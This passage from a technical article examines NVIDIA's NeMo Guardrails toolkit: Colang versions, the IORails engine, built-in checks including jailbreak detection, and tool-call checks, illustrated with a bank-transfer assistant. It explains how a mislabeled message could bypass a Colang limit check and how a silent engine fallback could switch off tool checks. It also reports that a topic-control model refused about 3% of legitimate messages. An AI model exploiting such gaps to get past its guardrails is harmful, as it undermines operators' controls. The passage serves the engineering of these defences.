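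The script has grown from 20 lines to 25, not counting blank ones. The imports and the activation lines are new, and every sample message now needs `user said` in front of it. Repeating that prefix would be tedious for an intent with thirty samples, but it lets the developer mix sentences with gestures in one definition.

Extracting the amount in Colang also creates a new risk. If the model returns 500 when the customer wrote 5,000, the limit check approves the wrong figure. If it returns "5,000 dollars", the Python function receives text instead of a number. The sample message "I want to send money to someone" contains no amount, so the model should return 0, which is below any limit, and the bot would offer to send 0 dollars. A real flow would need another branch that asks how much to send.

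### Still a beta

Colang has its own version numbers, separate from those of the toolkit. The dates for 2.0 come from NVIDIA's *CHANGELOG Colang* (2025):

| Colang version | Released | Toolkit releases |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | April 2023 | 0.1 to 0.7, and still the default in later ones |
| 2.0-alpha | 28 February 2024 | 0.8 |
| 2.0-beta | 8 May 2024 | 0.9 onward |

In the notes for version 0.8.2 in *Releases*, NVIDIA said that the toolkit would support both versions of the language until "Colang 1.0 is deprecated and removed". With release 0.9.0, NVIDIA said it expected 2.0 to leave beta and become the default in 0.11.0. But 0.11.0, released in late 2024, came with a fifth beta of Colang 2.0, whose fixes included the parsing of nested `if` and `else` blocks. A sixth beta followed in January 2025. In the changelog, most of the credited changes are by the user schuellc-nvidia, and Parisien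 is not among the named contributors.

In June 2026 NVIDIA's *Colang 2.0 Guide* still called the language a beta, and in August the general guide still gave 1.0 as the default. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for toolkit versions 0.24.0 and 0.24.1 mention no change to the beta status or the default. Version 0.25.0 came out on 19 November 2026, according to pepy.tech's *nemoguardrails* (2026). None of these documents gives a reason for the delay. NVIDIA has meanwhile improved 1.0 and built a newer engine, IORails, that does not accept 2.0, so replacing 1.0 no longer looks like a priority.

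The documentation is inconsistent about whether a 2.0 script can use the Guardrails Library, the toolkit's collection of ready-made rails. According to the general guide, the library is "not yet fully usable" from 2.0. Yet LLMRails, the engine that runs Colang flows, is documented by NVIDIA as running the built-in rails in both versions.

The guide's warning is probably left over from 2024. When 2.0-beta came out that May, it could not use the library, and NVIDIA promised to fix this in releases 0.10.0 and 0.11.0. The notes for 0.10.0 list "Colang 2.0 - Guardrails Library" among the changes, and the notes for 0.24.0 refer to packaged flows for both languages. NVIDIA has left other old text in place. Its *Recommended Next Steps*, still online in June 2026, describes 0.10.0 as a future release. The account in the LLMRails documentation is therefore more reliable, although it does not establish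 that every rail works equally well in both languages. The general guide also says that 2.0 lacks some options for generating replies, such as a log of which rails ran. The notes up to 0.11.1 record no fix for that, so this limitation may still exist.

Release 0.10.0 also brought a tool that converts scripts from 1.0 or 2.0-alpha. Alpha users needed it because the beta changed the syntax again, for instance from `orwhen` to `or when`, and renamed many library flows. The command `nemoguardrails convert` rewrites the files, and its `--validate` option checks the result for syntax errors. NVIDIA says the tool handles "a significant part of the conversion". The bank would still have to test the converted assistant as thoroughly as a new one, because a syntax check does not check whether its transfer flow is active or whether two flows that used to share a variable still do.

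## Which checks now run without Colang

A bank that only wants to screen messages for harmful content does not have to write any Colang. It can list ready-made checks in a configuration file:

```
rails:
  input:
    flows:
      - self check input
  output:
    flows:
      - self check output
```

The toolkit's original engine, LLMRails, runs each of these checks through a built-in Colang flow. In version 0.21.0, which GitPedia dates to 12 March 2026, NVIDIA added a second engine, IORails, which runs them without Colang. According to the release notes, IORails was at first an opt-in engine for checks such as content safety, staying on topic and detecting jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions). By November it could run most of the built-in checks.

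### How IORails runs a check

Version 0.24.0 gave every built-in check a manifest, a short declaration of what the check does and what it needs. The central part of a manifest for a made-up profanity check would look like this:

```
RailSurface(
    name="profanity check",
    direction=RailDirection.INPUT,
    action=CHECK_PROFANITY,
    bindings=(Binding.context("text", "user_message"),),
)
```

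The entry names a Python function to run before the model call and specifies the user's message as the function's `text` argument. IORails needs nothing more to call the function. According to NVIDIA's *Rail Manifest Reference*, a built-in check requires only two Python files, one for the manifest and one for the function, and the Colang files are optional.

According to NVIDIA's *Rail Engine Support*, both engines call the same function, so they reach the same decision to allow, block or rewrite a message. After a block, LLMRails uses a flow to determine the response, so the bank could write its own refusal, while IORails returns a fixed message.

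IORails can also start generating a reply while the input checks are still running, and discard it if a check fails. NVIDIA calls this speculative generation. It doesn't work for streamed replies. It also doesn't work when a check rewrites the message, for instance to mask an account number, because the model would read the original text. Rewriting also forces IORails to run its checks one after another. NVIDIA's *Engine Feature Support*, which compares the engines, describes IORails as optimized for low latency but gives no timings. IORails avoids the extra model calls of Colang 1.0's three-step process only because it doesn't label messages or choose next steps.

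### How the toolkit chooses an engine

NVIDIA recommends starting the toolkit through a Python class called `Guardrails`, which picks the engine. It chooses IORails if the configuration uses Colang 1.0 (the default, even if the developer writes no Colang), contains only supported kinds of rail, and does not include its own LLM object. IORails must also be able to run every check on the list. If any condition fails, `Guardrails` normally uses LLMRails for the whole configuration and logs the reason. A Colang 2.0 configuration therefore always uses LLMRails.

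The toolkit's bundled server still uses LLMRails by default. Developers can switch it to IORails by setting an environment variable, but NVIDIA describes this option as an early release. Many existing applications may therefore still run their checks through Colang, even if their developers have never looked at a Colang flow.

In late November 2026, the support table in NVIDIA's documentation listed 87 entry points for built-in checks. An entry point is a name a developer can put in the configuration, and one product often has several, such as one for input and one for output.

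| What the check examines | Entry points | LLMRails | IORails |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | 34 | 34 | 33 |
| Model's reply | 36 | 36 | 29 |
| Retrieved documents | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| A tool call | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| A tool's result | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 87 | 81 | 68 |

The text above NVIDIA's table gives totals of 86, 80 and 67, but the individual entries add up to the figures in the table. In mid-November the catalog had 78 entry points, with all 78 on LLMRails and 59 on IORails. It grew by nine in about two weeks. IORails gained all nine, and LLMRails gained three.

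### What still needs the Colang runtime

IORails cannot run 19 of the 87 checks. Eleven examine documents that the application has retrieved to help the model answer, and IORails has no retrieval step. Six more compare the model's reply with such documents, including `self check facts`, the toolkit's built-in check of whether the sources support an answer. IORails also lacks the check for invented answers, which needs the prompt that produced the reply, because only the Colang runtime keeps that prompt. The remaining one is a jailbreak check, which NVIDIA has blocked because of a problem with how its manifest declares software dependencies.

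These checks depend on the Colang runtime for data, but they don't need the language itself. The function behind `self check facts` needs the retrieved text, which another program could supply. NVIDIA could presumably add retrieval to IORails without adding Colang.

Dialog rails still need Colang, because the flow is itself the rule. The bank's transfer procedure, with its limit check and two branches, runs only on LLMRails, as does any Python function the bank writes as a custom action. Giving `check_transfer_limit` a manifest would not change this unless the bank also modified the toolkit, because the catalog searches only the toolkit's own library folder.

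A developer can still write some rules for IORails in plain language. The `self check input` rail uses a prompt the developer can change, and version 0.24.0 allows several such rails, each with its own prompt and model. The bank could have one for abusive language and another for requests for investment advice. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Catalog* warns that the example prompts are only a starting point and need further evaluation before production use.

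### Checks on tool calls

An LLM that uses function calling returns a tool call containing a function name, such as `transfer_money`, and its arguments. The application runs the function and sends back the result. IORails can check both the tool call and the result, but it does not run the function.

Two general checks cover the structure of tool calls and their results. The first blocks a call if the developer has not declared the tool or if the arguments don't match the declared format. For example, a call to `transfer_money` without an amount would fail if the amount is required. The second checks that each result belongs to an earlier call. According to NVIDIA's *Tool Calling*, neither uses an LLM, and both block the request if an error occurs while they run. Neither checks whether the arguments are correct, so a call with the wrong amount would still pass.

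A developer can also attach three kinds of checks to a particular tool, and these account for the six tool entry points in the table. The first searches for a text pattern, and the second asks an LLM whether the call is safe. The third uses Common Expression Language (CEL), a small language for writing conditions. For the bank, a CEL condition could reject any call to `transfer_money` above a fixed amount.

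A check on the tool call is a better place for a simple limit than a Colang flow. In the Colang 1.0 example, a mislabeled message could bypass the limit check. A check on the tool call runs regardless of what the customer wrote, because the money can't move until the model makes the call. But the condition can use only the arguments of the call or the content of the result. If every customer has a different limit, something outside the check has to look it up.

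NVIDIA says that checks on individual tools are available only on IORails "by design", but doesn't explain the design. Its mid-November comparison listed validation of tool calls and results for LLMRails too, but the October guide and the late November table list these checks only for IORails.

The fallback to LLMRails could therefore turn off every tool check. In October NVIDIA warned that a misspelled flow name in the tool section would trigger the fallback, and that the only sign would be a log message. By late November the toolkit raised an error if a configuration with checks on individual tools could not run on IORails. A developer who uses only the two general checks can set `require_iorails=True` to get an error as well.

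### Staying on topic without flows

The bank's rule against discussing politics no longer needs a flow either. NVIDIA now offers a model trained to check messages against a policy written in plain language.

The research behind this approach includes *CantTalkAboutThis*, the 2024 paper Parisien co-wrote. Sreedhar and colleagues had an LLM write detailed chatbot instructions for 60 situations per subject, then two conversations for each situation and five off-topic remarks for each conversation. Training on these dialogues taught a model to answer off-topic remarks with a standard refusal.

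Their harder test used remarks that two dialogue experts wrote for 20 banking conversations. GPT-4 Turbo deflected 53% of them. NVIDIA's 43-billion-parameter model deflected 10% before the training and 75% after it, or 95% when the training data came from the open model Mixtral instead of GPT-4 Turbo. The 95% version also turned away about 3% of legitimate messages. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 rose from 16% to 81%. The test is small and covers only banking, and Sreedhar and colleagues did not try Colang flows on the same conversations.

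The model trained in that experiment was the chatbot itself, but the toolkit handles topic control with a separate check, `topic safety check input`. This check uses its own model to classify the user's message before the main model answers, so the bank can change its main model without retraining anything. The check runs on both engines, but only on input, so it would not detect a reply that brought up politics after an on-topic question.

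Topic control replaces only part of what a flow can do. Sreedhar and colleagues sorted a sample of the instructions in their dataset and found that about 55% concerned the course of the conversation, such as what to tell the customer and when, while only about 2% named a forbidden subject. Yet their scoring recorded whether the chatbot deflected off-topic remarks and answered the others, not whether it took the right steps in the right order, as the bank's transfer flow is meant to ensure.

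### From the toolkit's language to its dialog tool

At the 2023 launch, NVIDIA's technical post presented Colang as the way to control a bot's behavior. The slides from the 2025 conference tutorial that Parisien co-authored give it a narrower role. They divide methods for guiding dialogue into multi-stage prompting, model alignment and guard models. They discuss Colang and Rasa's system under multi-stage prompting, and the topic-following research under model alignment.

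By October 2025, NVIDIA's product page introduced the toolkit as a way to orchestrate several guardrails, and listed content safety, topic control, personal data detection and jailbreak prevention. Colang appeared later on the page, as the means of "designing flexible dialogue flows". The engine documentation of November 2026 makes a similar distinction between LLMRails, for custom dialog, and IORails, for fast checks.

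Outside companies also use the toolkit mainly as a filter. A September guide from Red Hat (2026) sets up a NeMo Guardrails server with checks that need no LLM, so the configuration contains a dummy value in place of the key to an LLM service. Etikala (2026), in *Add NeMo Guardrails to a LangGraph agent on OpenShift AI*, puts the toolkit in front of a banking agent as a proxy, without changing the agent's code. The agent's own program can keep managing the conversation while the toolkit inspects what passes through. Red Hat's undated manual, *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails*, likewise describes controlling a model's input and output, and agents' tool calls.

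Colang is still used in this kind of deployment. The software company Alauda says in its guide *NeMo Guardrails* that a typical configuration includes a file of Colang flows that implement the input and output rails. Such a file may do little more than call a Python function and stop if it returns false.

### Two ways to read the change

For moderation, the more convincing reading is that simple checks never needed a language and dialog still does, rather than that NVIDIA is confining Colang to dialog. A Python function or a model always did the checking, and a manifest now does what the surrounding flow did, except let the developer choose the response.

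Tool calls fit the first reading better. NVIDIA redesigned Colang partly for agents that trigger actions, yet a Colang 2.0 application cannot use the new checks on individual tools. The bank also could not combine those checks with its Colang 1.0 transfer flow in one configuration, because the flow needs LLMRails and the checks need IORails. It would have to run two layers or choose between them. NVIDIA's use of CEL also suggests that the company has no general objection to small languages, although CEL expresses single conditions rather than procedures.

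The claim that dialog still needs Colang is harder to assess. IORails doesn't run dialog rails because NVIDIA built it without the Colang runtime, so we can't tell from their absence whether another approach would work. In the Observe.AI experiment, an ordinary program kept track of the steps and improved the results without Colang. The bank's transfer procedure needs something to hold its steps and branches, but a Python program could do that.
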